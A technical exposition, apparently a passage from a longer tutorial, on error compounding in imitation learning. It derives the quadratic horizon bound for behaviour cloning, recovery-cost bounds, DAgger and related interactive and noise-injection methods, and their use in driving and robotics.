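A policy that errs on one step in 1,000 may therefore have a total cost up to 10 higher than the expert's over 100 steps, and up to 1,000 higher over 1,000 steps.

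### Proof of the bound

Assume the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action in the state the expert has reached at step t. Then ε is the average of ε₁, …, ε_T, so their sum is Tε.

Suppose two cars start together, one driven by the expert and the other by the learner, and chance events such as a gust of wind affect both cars alike whenever they are in the same state.

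1. Until the learner's first error, the two cars are always in the same state. The first error can come at step k only if the learner chooses wrongly in the state the expert has reached, which has probability εₖ. The probability of any error by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which is at most Tε.
2. If there has been no error by step t, both cars have the same cost at that step. Otherwise the learner's cost is at most 1 higher. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most Tε.
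3. There are T steps, so the total extra cost is at most T · Tε = T²ε.

*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, by Syed and Schapire, reaches the same bound more directly. At most a fraction Tε of drives contain an error, and the total loss on any drive is at most T, so multiplying the two gives T²ε.

The bound is slightly loose. If errors are equally likely at every time step, the sum in step 1 of the proof is tε rather than Tε, and the total is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. The extra cost can't exceed T, so the theorem is informative only when ε is below 1/T.

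Error needs a different definition when the expert doesn't always take the same action in a given state. Syed and Schapire allowed for such experts, but their general bound for a deterministic learner is 2√ε · T², which is 20 times larger than T²ε when ε is 0.01. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved the T²ε bound with ε as the average total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the learner and the expert give to any set of actions. For a deterministic learner, it equals the probability that the expert takes a different action, so the square root is unnecessary.

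### Two tasks with quadratic growth

Consider a road along a clifftop. At each step the learner has a probability ε of steering over the edge, independently of earlier steps. Every step from that error onwards has a cost of 1, and nothing can bring the car back. The expert never falls and pays nothing. The probability that the learner has fallen by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, so its expected cost is

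Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = T − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ]/ε, with t running from 1 to T

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the expected loss is about 37 steps. The car falls in 63% of drives, and a drive with a fall loses 59 of its 100 steps on average. If each error affected only one step, the expected loss would be Tε = 1 step.

The other task is older. Ross and colleagues credit Kääriäinen with showing in 2006 that quadratic growth can occur when a predictor has to continue a sequence. During training its input is the previous correct output, and in use its input is its own previous output. With an error rate of ε in training, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be

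T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

Ross and colleagues give the formula without a derivation, but a simple model produces it. Suppose the correct sequence alternates between 0 and 1. At each step the predictor should flip its own previous output, but with probability ε it repeats that output instead. After one such slip, the predictor is out of phase with the correct sequence, so every prediction is wrong until another slip puts it back in phase.

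Let pₜ be the probability that output t is wrong. This happens if the previous output was wrong and there is no slip now, or if the previous output was right and there is one:

pₜ = (1 − ε)pₜ₋₁ + ε(1 − pₜ₋₁), with p₀ = 0

The solution is pₜ = [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ]/2, and summing pₜ from t = 1 to T gives the formula. For T = 100, the formula gives about 28.7 mistakes if ε = 0.01 and about 4.7 if ε = 0.001.

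Unlike the car, the predictor can recover, but only by slipping again. A run of wrong outputs lasts 1/ε steps on average, which for ε = 0.01 is 100 steps, the length of the whole task. The table compares the two tasks for ε = 0.001.

| Horizon T | Cost if each error costs one step | Clifftop road | Alternating sequence | Upper bound (T²ε or T, whichever is smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 10 |
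| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 4,750 | 10,000 |

Increasing the horizon T from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the total error in both tasks. The quadratic growth ends when T is well above 1/ε. By then the car has almost certainly fallen and the predictor is wrong about half the time, so each further step adds a constant amount of error.

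Reaching the upper bound exactly takes a more contrived learner. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a task called CLIFF, in which a single mistake can leave the learner permanently stuck in a bad state. The learner errs with probability εT in the first state and never again. Its average error rate on the expert's states is still ε, but a mistake incurs a cost of 1 at all T steps, so the expected cost is εT · T = T²ε. Ross and Bagnell's own example has the same form. Its total cost is (1 − εT)J(π⋆) + T²ε, as if the learner incurred a cost of 1 at every step with probability εT and otherwise incurred the expert's cost.

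### What the worst case depends on

The theorem assumes only that the learner has error rate ε on states the expert visits, so the learner may do anything in other states. It also allows tasks in which one mistake increases the loss at every later step. Quadratic growth requires mistakes with lasting effects, which can arise in two ways.

On the clifftop road, the effects of an error last whatever the learner does next, because no action can undo the fall. Suppose instead that the road crosses a flat, empty field, and a step costs 1 if it leaves the car outside its lane and 0 otherwise. The expert could steer back into the lane in one step, but a cloned policy has no examples of this and may well drive straight on through the field. If it errs in the lane with probability 0.01 per step and never steers back, its expected cost over 100 steps is again about 37. If it were as reliable in the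 field as in the lane, its expected cost would be 1.

So the worst case can occur even when every mistake is recoverable, because a learner with a low error rate on the expert's states may still fail to recover.

Quadratic growth also depends on holding ε fixed as T grows, which isn't reasonable for every task. In the CLIFF example, an ε of 0.001 means that the learner gets the first decision wrong 10% of the time if T = 100 and 50% of the time if T = 500, but a longer task doesn't make the first decision harder. If the learner's error rate on that decision stayed at 10%, ε would fall as 0.1/T and the cost would be 0.1T, which is linear in the horizon. A fixed ε is more natural on the clifftop road, where the learner can fall at every step.

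Still, one might expect ε to fall as T grows, because longer recordings contain more examples. Foster and colleagues explain why this isn't guaranteed. For behaviour cloning with the 0-1 loss, a realizable problem and n recordings, the standard bound on the error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant,

ε ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The bound contains n but not T, because the steps within one recording depend on each other, and Foster and colleagues note that it can't be improved in general, even for a class of only two policies. Combined with the theorem, it gives an extra cost of order T²/n, so doubling the horizon can take four times as many recordings to guarantee the same total cost. (Foster and colleagues also show that training with the log loss can avoid the quadratic growth in some settings.)

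The theorem only converts an error rate into a cost. It doesn't show that any sensible method would produce a policy with that error rate. Ross and Bagnell's example proves that the conversion can't be improved, but it doesn't prove that the task is hard to learn. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning matches the expert exactly in that example after a single demonstration.

The theorem also treats every action as simply right or wrong. This suits a choice between left, straight and right, but a learned steering angle is almost never exactly equal to the expert's, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound useless. (Errors can grow even faster in such tasks: *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts the relatively benign discrete case with exponential growth in continuous control.)

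### Recovery cost

In the proof, every step after an error counted as a loss. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, identify this as where improvement might be possible. The probability of having erred before step t keeps rising with t, but the probability of still being off course need not rise if the learner corrects its mistakes quickly. Doing so requires some knowledge of how actions change the state. For example, a driver who has left the road has to know which way to turn the wheel to get back.

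The recovery cost u measures how much damage one wrong action can do when somebody competent takes over. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the expected total cost from step t to the end if the driver takes action a in state s at step t and the expert acts from then on. Then u is the largest value of

Qₜ(s, a) − Qₜ(s, π⋆(s))

over all steps t, all actions a and all states s that the learner can reach at step t. Ross and colleagues use it in a companion to the first theorem. Let ε now be the learner's error rate on its own states, drawn from d_π. Then

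J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε

The proof hands control from the learner to the expert at different times. Let Jₜ be the expected total cost of a drive in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then J₀ = J(π⋆) and J_T = J(π), and the difference between them splits into T small changes:

J(π) − J(π⋆) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_T − J_T₋₁)

Each change Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁ compares two drives that differ only in who chooses the action at step t. In both drives, the learner acts for the first t − 1 steps and the expert acts after step t, so both reach step t with the learner's distribution of states. If the learner would choose the same action as the expert at step t, the change is zero. Otherwise, it is at most u. So Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁ is at most u times the learner's error probability at step t, and the T changes add up to at most uTε.

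Both versions of the 37-point loss fit this bound, but for opposite reasons. The table assumes that T = 100 and that no action counts as an error after a car goes over the cliff.

| | Clifftop road | Road through a field |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the expert's states | 1% | 1% |
| Recovery cost u | 100 | 1 |
| Error rate on the learner's own states | 0.6% | 37% |
| Bound uTε | 63 | 37 |
| Actual extra cost | 37 | 37 |

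In the field, u is as small as it could be, and the entire problem is the learner's error rate on its own states. DAgger could lower that rate by having the expert label those states. On the cliff, the learner's error rate is already lower on its own states than on the expert's states, but each error can lose 100 steps.

Swamy and colleagues give two similar examples. In CLIFF, the recovery cost is as large as T. In LOOP, the learner can enter a state that no demonstration contains and keep making errors there until the end, but the recovery cost is 1 because the expert would go straight back. They also prove that when recovery costs are of order T, in some tasks an error rate of κ in a single state leads to an extra cost of order κT², even if the learner can ask the expert about any state it reaches. To keep the cost linear in T in such a task, the learner's error rate would have to shrink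 in proportion to 1/T.

### What makes the recovery cost large or small

The recovery cost u is small if the expert can soon return to the states it would have been in without the error. Ross and colleagues show that if the effect of a wrong action on the distribution of later states shrinks by a factor of e^(−δ) at each step, then u is at most of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), however long the task is. For instance, if half of the effect remains after each step, the effects over all steps sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

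The value of u also depends on how cost is defined. In the alternating sequence, suppose the expert is the rule "flip the previous symbol". If the cost is the number of outputs that differ from the correct sequence, a slip on the first step makes every output wrong even when the expert continues from there, so u = T. If the cost is the number of times the predictor fails to flip, u = 1, because the expert would never fail to flip again. When T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the same slips give a total cost of 28.7 by the first measure and 1 by the second. Ross and colleagues note that u is at most 1 whenever the cost is disagreement with the expert. A low error rate on the learner's own states therefore prevents this kind of growth if the learner only has to agree with the expert, but might not if it has to keep a car on the road.

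Because u is a maximum, one dangerous state is enough to make it large. On the toy road, a wrong action in the centre does no harm if the expert then takes over, since the expert steers straight back from the shoulder. But a wrong action on the shoulder at step 2 puts the car in the ditch for the remaining T − 2 steps, so u = T − 2. A learner that occasionally strayed onto the shoulder but always steered back would have the same u. It would never end up in the ditch, so the bound uTε can be far too pessimistic for it.

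Switching drivers in the other order helps with this. Let the expert drive first and hand over to the learner. Two drives that differ only in who acts at step t now reach that step with the expert's distribution of states, and the learner takes over afterwards. The same argument gives

J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + u′Tε

where ε is again the error rate on the expert's states, and u′ is the most that one wrong action can add if the learner itself acts from then on. Swamy and colleagues use the same expansion to analyze behaviour cloning. Without any information about the learner's behaviour off the expert's path, the only safe value for u′ is T, which gives back the original theorem. If the learner does know how to recover, u′ may be small, and a low error on demonstrations is then enough for a low total cost. This is presumably why Kieto's cloned policy could drive for hours.

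*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recommends a similar reading of T, as the number of steps over which a mistake can propagate rather than the total number of decisions. Suppose a driving task has 1,000 steps, but someone puts the car back in the centre after every tenth step. The task is then 100 separate tasks of ten steps each. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 100 × 10² × 0.001 = 10, rather than 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000.

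In tasks without a fixed end, the analysis often discounts a reward k steps ahead by a factor γᵏ. These factors sum to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99, and this sum replaces T as the horizon. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that the loss can grow with the square of this horizon too. In its example, only the first choice matters, because it leads to one of two states that last forever. The expert picks them with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the clone with 85% and 15%. The clone's average error is small because it is spread over all the later steps, and the loss relative to that error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)².

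*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) concludes that standard imitation learning doesn't reliably produce policies that recover from errors. It tracked how errors spread from individual states in imitation-learned policies that commit to several actions at a time. Few states clearly damped errors, whether the policy carried out its remaining planned actions or made a new plan. Where the rate of spread could be determined, errors often grew. These rates don't translate directly into values of u′, because the growth levelled off over longer periods and a growing deviation isn't always costly. The paper recommends training explicitly for recovery by exposing policies to deviations that they have to correct.

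## Training on the states the learner visits

The cloned policy's training data had no examples of what to do on the shoulder of the toy road. One way to provide them is to let the policy drive and ask the expert for the right action in every state the policy reaches. But training on the expert's answers changes the policy, which changes the states it reaches next.

### One policy per step, and mixtures of policies

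Ross and Bagnell proposed forward training, which avoids this circularity by training a separate policy for each time step. The expert first labels the starting states, and π₁ learns from those labels. Then π₁ acts for one step, the expert labels the resulting states, and π₂ learns from those labels. This continues up to π_T. The earlier policies are already fixed when πₜ trains, so πₜ learns from exactly the distribution of states it will act on in use.

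Suppose every policy on the toy road still misclassifies a tenth of the images in the centre. A tenth of the training examples for π₂ now come from the shoulder, with the label "left". If π₂ and its successors learn this label, the car always returns to the centre, and the expected cost falls from 0.29 to 0 even though accuracy in the centre has not improved.

Forward training achieves the bound uTε, where u is the recovery cost and ε is the average error of the T policies on their own training distributions. But it is impractical for long tasks. A lap of the racing game would need about 1,000 policies, and training can't stop until all of them are trained.

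SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), from the same paper, uses a slowly changing mixture of policies and randomly draws which one acts at each step. At first the expert makes every decision. In round n, a new policy learns to imitate the expert on the states that the current mixture visits, and takes over a share α(1 − α)^(n−1) of the decisions from the expert. After n rounds the expert's share is (1 − α)ⁿ, which is 12% for α = 0.1 and n = 20. Finally, the algorithm removes the expert and rescales the other shares to sum to 1.

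If a new policy takes over a small share α of the decisions, the chance that it acts at all during a drive of T steps is at most Tα. When Tα is small, the distribution of states can't change much, so the training states stay relevant. But small changes also make training slow. The guarantee of near-linear growth in T uses an α of order 1/T² and about T² log T rounds.

SMILe resembles SEARN, which Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) developed in *Search-based Structured Prediction* for outputs with many parts, such as a label for every word in a sentence. SEARN treats the output as a sequence of decisions and trains a classifier to make them. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) restates SEARN's guarantee, which for T decisions uses a mixing rate of 1/T³ and up to 2T³ ln T rounds, or about 4,600 rounds for ten decisions. Conservative policy iteration, a reinforcement learning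 method from 2002, also mixes in each new policy gradually, but it searches for policies that increase the reward and doesn't need an expert.

A mixture also keeps its early, poor policies, and any of them may get to choose the next action.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues pool the data from all rounds and train one policy on it. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy π̂₁.
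2. In round i, drive with a mixture of the expert and the learner. At each step the expert's action is used with probability βᵢ, and otherwise that of π̂ᵢ.
3. Have the expert label every state visited, including those where the learner acted.
4. Add these labelled states to the dataset.
5. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole dataset.
6. After N rounds, return the policy that performed best in validation.

Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round collects ordinary demonstrations. The simplest version sets β to 0 in later rounds, but β can also be reduced gradually, for example by half each round. Gradual reduction can help because an early policy may spend most of its time in states that a better policy would never reach. The theory only requires the average of the βᵢ to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

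### Why one of the policies must do well

The proof uses online learning, the theory of learners that face a new loss function in every round. In round i the learner commits to a policy π̂ᵢ and then incurs the loss ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ). The loss functions can change arbitrarily, even in response to the learner's choices. The learner's average regret is

γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − ε_N, with ε_N = the minimum over π in Π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π)

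Here ε_N is the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if γ_N goes to zero or below as N grows. Follow-the-Leader, which always picks the policy with the smallest total loss so far, is no-regret for strongly convex losses (those that curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount). Its γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N.

DAgger is Follow-the-Leader with a particular choice of loss. Ignoring the expert's share of the driving, the loss in round i is

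ℓᵢ(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π̂ᵢ

Retraining on all the data minimizes the sum of these losses. And ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is the loss of π̂ᵢ on its own states, which is what we want to be small. The smallest of N numbers is at most their average, so

min ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) = ε_N + γ_N

At least one policy in the sequence therefore has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it visits. This policy may not be the last one, so DAgger ends with a validation step.

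Letting the expert drive some of the time adds a small term to the error bound. The probability that the expert acts at least once in a drive is at most Tβᵢ, so when βᵢ is well below 1/T, the states visited in round i are distributed nearly as they would be if the learner drove alone.

Combining this with the recovery cost gives the main result. With a number of rounds of order uT, up to logarithmic factors, DAgger finds a policy with

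J(π̂) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't grow with T. The theorem assumes that the expert can label any state the learner reaches. It also assumes a bounded, strongly convex loss that is at least as large as the 0-1 loss. The training loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover most current uses of DAgger. Finally, it assumes unlimited drives in each round. With a fixed number of drives per round, the basic version of the proof needs on the order of u²T² rounds.

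The bound is useful only if ε_N is small, meaning that a single policy in the class can imitate the expert well on all the collected states, including those that only poor early policies reached. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, construct an example where this fails. It resembles a road with three forks, where the policy class contains only "always left" and "always right".

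At the first fork the expert chooses left, but a car that tries to go left slips to the right a quarter of the time. At the next two forks, the expert goes left if the car went left at the first fork and right if it went right. The policy "always left" makes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 mistakes per drive on average, and "always right" makes one.

Suppose DAgger starts from a single demonstration in which the car happened to slip. The data contain one "left" and two "rights", so the best fit is "always right". Each drive with that policy adds another "left" and two more "rights", so DAgger never switches. It has no regret, because on these states "always left" would make two mistakes per drive instead of one. Behaviour cloning with enough demonstrations would find the better policy. DAgger would usually find it too if it started from more demonstrations. The problem would disappear if the policy class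 contained a policy that could distinguish the two branches.

### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three tasks. In Super Tux Kart, the racing game in which more laps of human driving had not reduced falls, each method ran for 20 rounds of one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. DAgger's kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe's kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, partly because the random mixture sometimes chose bad actions. (SMILe used α = 0.1, far above the rate in its guarantee, which would have made 20 rounds almost useless.)

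In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner had four linear classifiers, one for each button, and received 5,000 new examples per round. The player trained by behavioral cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed how to get over one from right beside it. DAgger's player also got stuck at first, but the expert then labelled those states.

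The average stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's player covered 2,980 of these on average when the expert played only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional help from the expert freed Mario when he got stuck at obstacles in the early rounds, so the data contained fewer near-identical images of the same obstacle. DAgger also beat SMILe and every version of SEARN they tried.

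The third task was to read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger, which supplied the classifier's own guesses during training. The gain was small, but the previous guess was only a small part of the input, so earlier guesses had little influence on later ones. SEARN did about as well, even when it replaced the whole policy in every round.

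### The cost of asking people

A planning program can easily label thousands of states, but people find it hard to say what they would have done while someone else is in control. Laskey and colleagues asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by remote control. Each then trained two policies, one by giving 40 more demonstrations and the other by correcting 40 of the robot's own attempts. The order varied between students. To make corrections, the students watched the robot at half speed and marked the right movement with a mouse. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with corrections about 40%.

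The corrections were inconsistent. When five of the students tried to reproduce their own remote-control movements with the mouse, the correlation was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. The robot's mistakes also led to states that needed more complicated manoeuvres, which may have made the corrections harder to learn. This was a small pilot study, but it shows that it is a strong assumption that an expert will answer correctly in every state.

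Laskey and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 100 random grid worlds with a perfect simulated expert. Querying the expert on the learner's states helped a lot with linear classifiers but made almost no difference with deep decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy.

In a car, the expert's lack of control is dangerous as well as inconvenient. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that even sharing control through β can confuse a human driver. The car responds to the steering wheel only some of the time, which feels like a delay, and people tend to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the learner drives until the human decides to take over. The human then has full control until the car is safe again, and only this recovery goes into the dataset.

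The test task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning, as measured by collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the human had less control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse, but did not test this directly.

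Takeovers require the human to notice trouble in time, and a mistake that doesn't look dangerous gets no label. The proof for DAgger also doesn't apply, because the labelled states come from the human's recovery and aren't a fair sample of the states the learner visits.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Another option is to disturb the expert. In DART (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), random noise pushes the robot off course during a demonstration, and the supervisor has to bring it back. The dataset records the supervisor's intended action at each step. On the toy road, noise that sometimes sent the expert's car onto the shoulder would be enough to add "shoulder: left" to the data. Pomerleau altered camera images for the same purpose, but in DART a person demonstrates the correction, so no one has to work out a formula for it.

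The noise should resemble the errors that the learner will make, which are unknown before training. DART estimates them by training a policy on the first demonstrations and measuring how its actions differ from the supervisor's. It then draws Gaussian noise with the covariance of those differences, scaled to the error expected of the final policy, so the noise is largest in the directions where the policy errs most.

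On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger. For the humanoid, the most complex robot, it needed about a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5% during training, whereas the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned 80% less than the supervisor. Adding equal noise in all directions, without trying to match the learner's errors, worked badly.

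Four people then taught a real robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard, with 40 demonstrations per method. The robot succeeded 49% of the time with cloning and 79% with DART. Doubling the noise in DART lowered the success rate to 72%, possibly because the disturbances made the task too hard for the supervisors. The noisy demonstrations stay fairly close to the supervisor's path, so they mainly teach recovery from small deviations. DART offers no advantage if the learner can represent the supervisor perfectly and has enough data.

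### Stored demonstrations and a simulator

Sometimes the expert is no longer available, but there are recordings and a good simulator. Spencer and colleagues asked when these are enough, and distinguished three regimes:

| Regime | Does the class contain the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Behaviour cloning with enough data |
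| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | An expert who answers questions |

In the Goldilocks regime, no state is more than C times as common under the learner as under the expert. If a cloned policy has error rate ε on the expert's states, its error rate on its own states is therefore at most Cε. Putting this into the bound based on recovery cost gives an extra cost of at most TCuε. The quadratic bound still holds too, so

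J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

For T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, u = 5 and C = 10, the first term is 50 and the second is 1,000. The performance loss from cloning is thus already linear in the horizon if C and u don't grow with it.

ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is a family of algorithms that aim to remove the factor C. The basic version runs the learner in the simulator to find out which states it visits. It then estimates the ratio of the learner's to the expert's density at each recorded state, uses the ratios as importance weights, and retrains. Because the new policy visits different states, ALICE repeats this over many rounds and adds up the losses, much as DAgger adds up data. The bound for a version with one policy per step is

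J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + uT(ε + γ)

where ε is now the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. In the example, the extra cost would be at most 5 if the ratios were exact and the weighted error was also 0.001. A misspecified class may not be able to achieve the same error on both distributions, though. The analysis also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, weights of up to C can reduce the effective sample size by a factor of up to C, so some of the cost returns as a need for more recordings.

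Other versions of ALICE compare the states that the learner's and the expert's actions lead to, instead of the actions themselves. One of them needs no limit on the density ratio, but requires that the learner can return to the expert's distribution of states in one step.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. Their experiments don't test this, because plain cloning did so well on the standard benchmarks that ALICE had little to improve. The Mario example belongs to the hard regime because the classifiers were linear and the planner never stood right beside an obstacle. No weighting of the planner's recordings could therefore have taught the player to get unstuck.

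### Counting labels instead of demonstrations

In the easy regime, whether interaction helps can depend on how labelled data is counted. Foster and colleagues showed that, when counting whole labelled trajectories, no interactive method can improve in general on cloning with the log loss. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labelled states and reach a different conclusion.

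Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the drive, asks the expert about that state alone, and updates the policy before the next drive. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class Π, then after N labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most

uT · [log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)] / N

With the same number of labels, cloning uses N/T complete demonstrations, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee is then of order RT log|Π|/N, where R is the largest possible total cost of a drive. Stagger's bound has u in place of R. If one answer from the expert is as expensive as k recorded labels, Stagger has the better guarantee as long as k is well below R/u. With R = 1,000 and u = 5, R/u is 200, so an answer could be many times as expensive as a recorded label and Stagger would still have the better guarantee.

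Stagger benefits because each label can change the policy before the expert gives the next one, whereas an expert who labels a whole drive gives all T labels for the same policy. However, Stagger needs a new drive for every label, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

On several of four simulated robot tasks, each 1,000 steps long, Stagger matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, and the gains were larger on the harder tasks. Li and Zhang also propose a hybrid that first rules out every policy inconsistent with the stored demonstrations, then asks the expert for labels. Its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee for either data source alone, and they construct a task in which it needs far less labelling than either.

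### Corrections in current driving and robot systems

Recent driving research mostly replaces the human expert with a program. Gao and colleagues used DAgger to retrain openpilot's driving model, which has 382 million parameters. Over several rounds, the latest policy drove through simulated scenes (719 in the main simulator), and a program with access to the map labelled each state with a path back to the lane. Collecting the data took about 28 GPU-hours, and training took about eight.

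The teacher can also be a policy with better information than the student. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), reinforcement learning first trains a teacher in an abstract simulator without camera images. A student that receives only images then learns from it by DAgger, with the student controlling every car in the scene. Training the student directly by reinforcement learning would be much more expensive, because each step of experience requires running and updating a large network. (On-policy distillation does something similar for language models.)

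*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) derives both the simulator and the teacher from recordings of human driving. A neural network generates the images the car would see as it moves. The network also receives a later part of the recording, so it can plan a path from wherever the learner is to where the human driver went. The learner trains on these paths, and the resulting policy runs on real cars. A policy trained only on the recordings had lower error on recorded data than this one but failed the tests in which it had to drive.

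Simulated images can introduce shortcuts of their own. Goff and colleagues also shifted real images to new viewpoints, much as Pomerleau had done. This distorted the images more the farther the viewpoint moved from the original position, and the policy learned to infer the right correction from the distortion.

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) avoids a different shortcut in models that predict the paths of road users. The model makes a prediction, moves to the resulting position, and predicts again, with the recorded future as the target. If training could adjust the first prediction to reduce the second error, the model might learn to move to positions from which prediction is easy, instead of learning to recover. The method therefore prevents the second error from influencing the first prediction during training. The resulting model generalized better when it had to replan more often than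 in training.

Human takeovers are still common on real robots. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses them for a robot that folds clothes, because demonstrations rarely include the many ways folding can go wrong. *DexHiL* (2026) extends them to hands with many joints, and notes that earlier work had mostly used simple grippers.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, because imitation alone can at best match the demonstrations. The robot learns from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. A second network estimates how close each attempt is to success, which indicates whether an action helped. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains come from the whole combination, so they don't show how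 much the corrections contributed.

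## Whether the quadratic penalty is unavoidable

Until 2024, the usual view was that the number of recordings cloning needs grows with T², as the T²ε theorem suggested, and that interaction with the expert removes one factor of T, as DAgger's uTε bound suggested. But neither result determines how low an error rate a learner can reach with n recordings, or whether a better method could learn more from the same recordings.

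### Tabular tasks

In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues answered both questions for tabular tasks, where the number of states |S| is finite and the learner stores a separate action for each state at each time step.

A cloned policy copies the expert wherever some recording passed through the same state at the same step. A state with probability p at a given step is missing from all n recordings at that step with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the error rate, which is less than 1/n for every p. Summing over the states gives an error rate below |S|/n, so by the T²ε theorem, the extra cost is at most |S|T²/n.

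No method can do better by more than a constant factor in every tabular task. The proof uses a task in which a new state arrives at random after every correct action. Most states are rare, with a probability of about 1/n each, so at every step there is a chance of order |S|/n that the learner faces a state it has no recording of at that step. It then has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to a dead end, where it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. Asking the expert questions doesn't help, because a learner that leaves the expert's path lands in the dead end, where there is nothing more to learn. It learns most by following the expert, which only produces ordinary recordings.

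In that task even the expert can't recover from a mistake. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues therefore studied tasks with a small recovery cost u in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021). A learner that can query the expert then has an extra cost of order u|S|T/n, up to logarithms. Without interaction, any method still has an extra cost of order |S|T²/n on some tasks, even if u is 1. With 10 states, 100 steps, 10,000 recordings and u = 1, the formulas give 0.1 with interaction and 10 without it, ignoring constants. This was the best evidence that interaction removes a factor of T, but it applies only when mistakes are recoverable.

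Knowing the transition rule also helps. The 2020 paper's MIMIC-MD method copies the expert on states that appear in one half of the recordings. On other states, it uses the transition rule to pick actions that make the learner's drives resemble those in the other half. This reduces the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's to order |S|T^(3/2)/n.

The 2021 paper also gave an early example of avoiding the quadratic penalty. When the expert chooses actions by a linear rule with d coefficients, cloning does worse than the expert by an amount of order dT²/n if the coefficients differ between steps. If the same coefficients apply at every step, fitting them differently reduces this gap to order dT/n, without any interaction.

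### The likelihood of a whole drive

Foster and colleagues extended this to policy classes of any kind, using a method that was already standard. Write o for a complete drive, with states s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T. Its probability under a policy π is

P^π(o) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_T | s_T)

The factors for the first state and the transitions are the same for every policy, so the policy with the smallest log loss, summed over all recorded steps, also gives the complete recordings the highest probability. Log-loss cloning is therefore maximum likelihood with n independent examples, each a whole drive, and the dependence between steps within a drive is no longer a problem.

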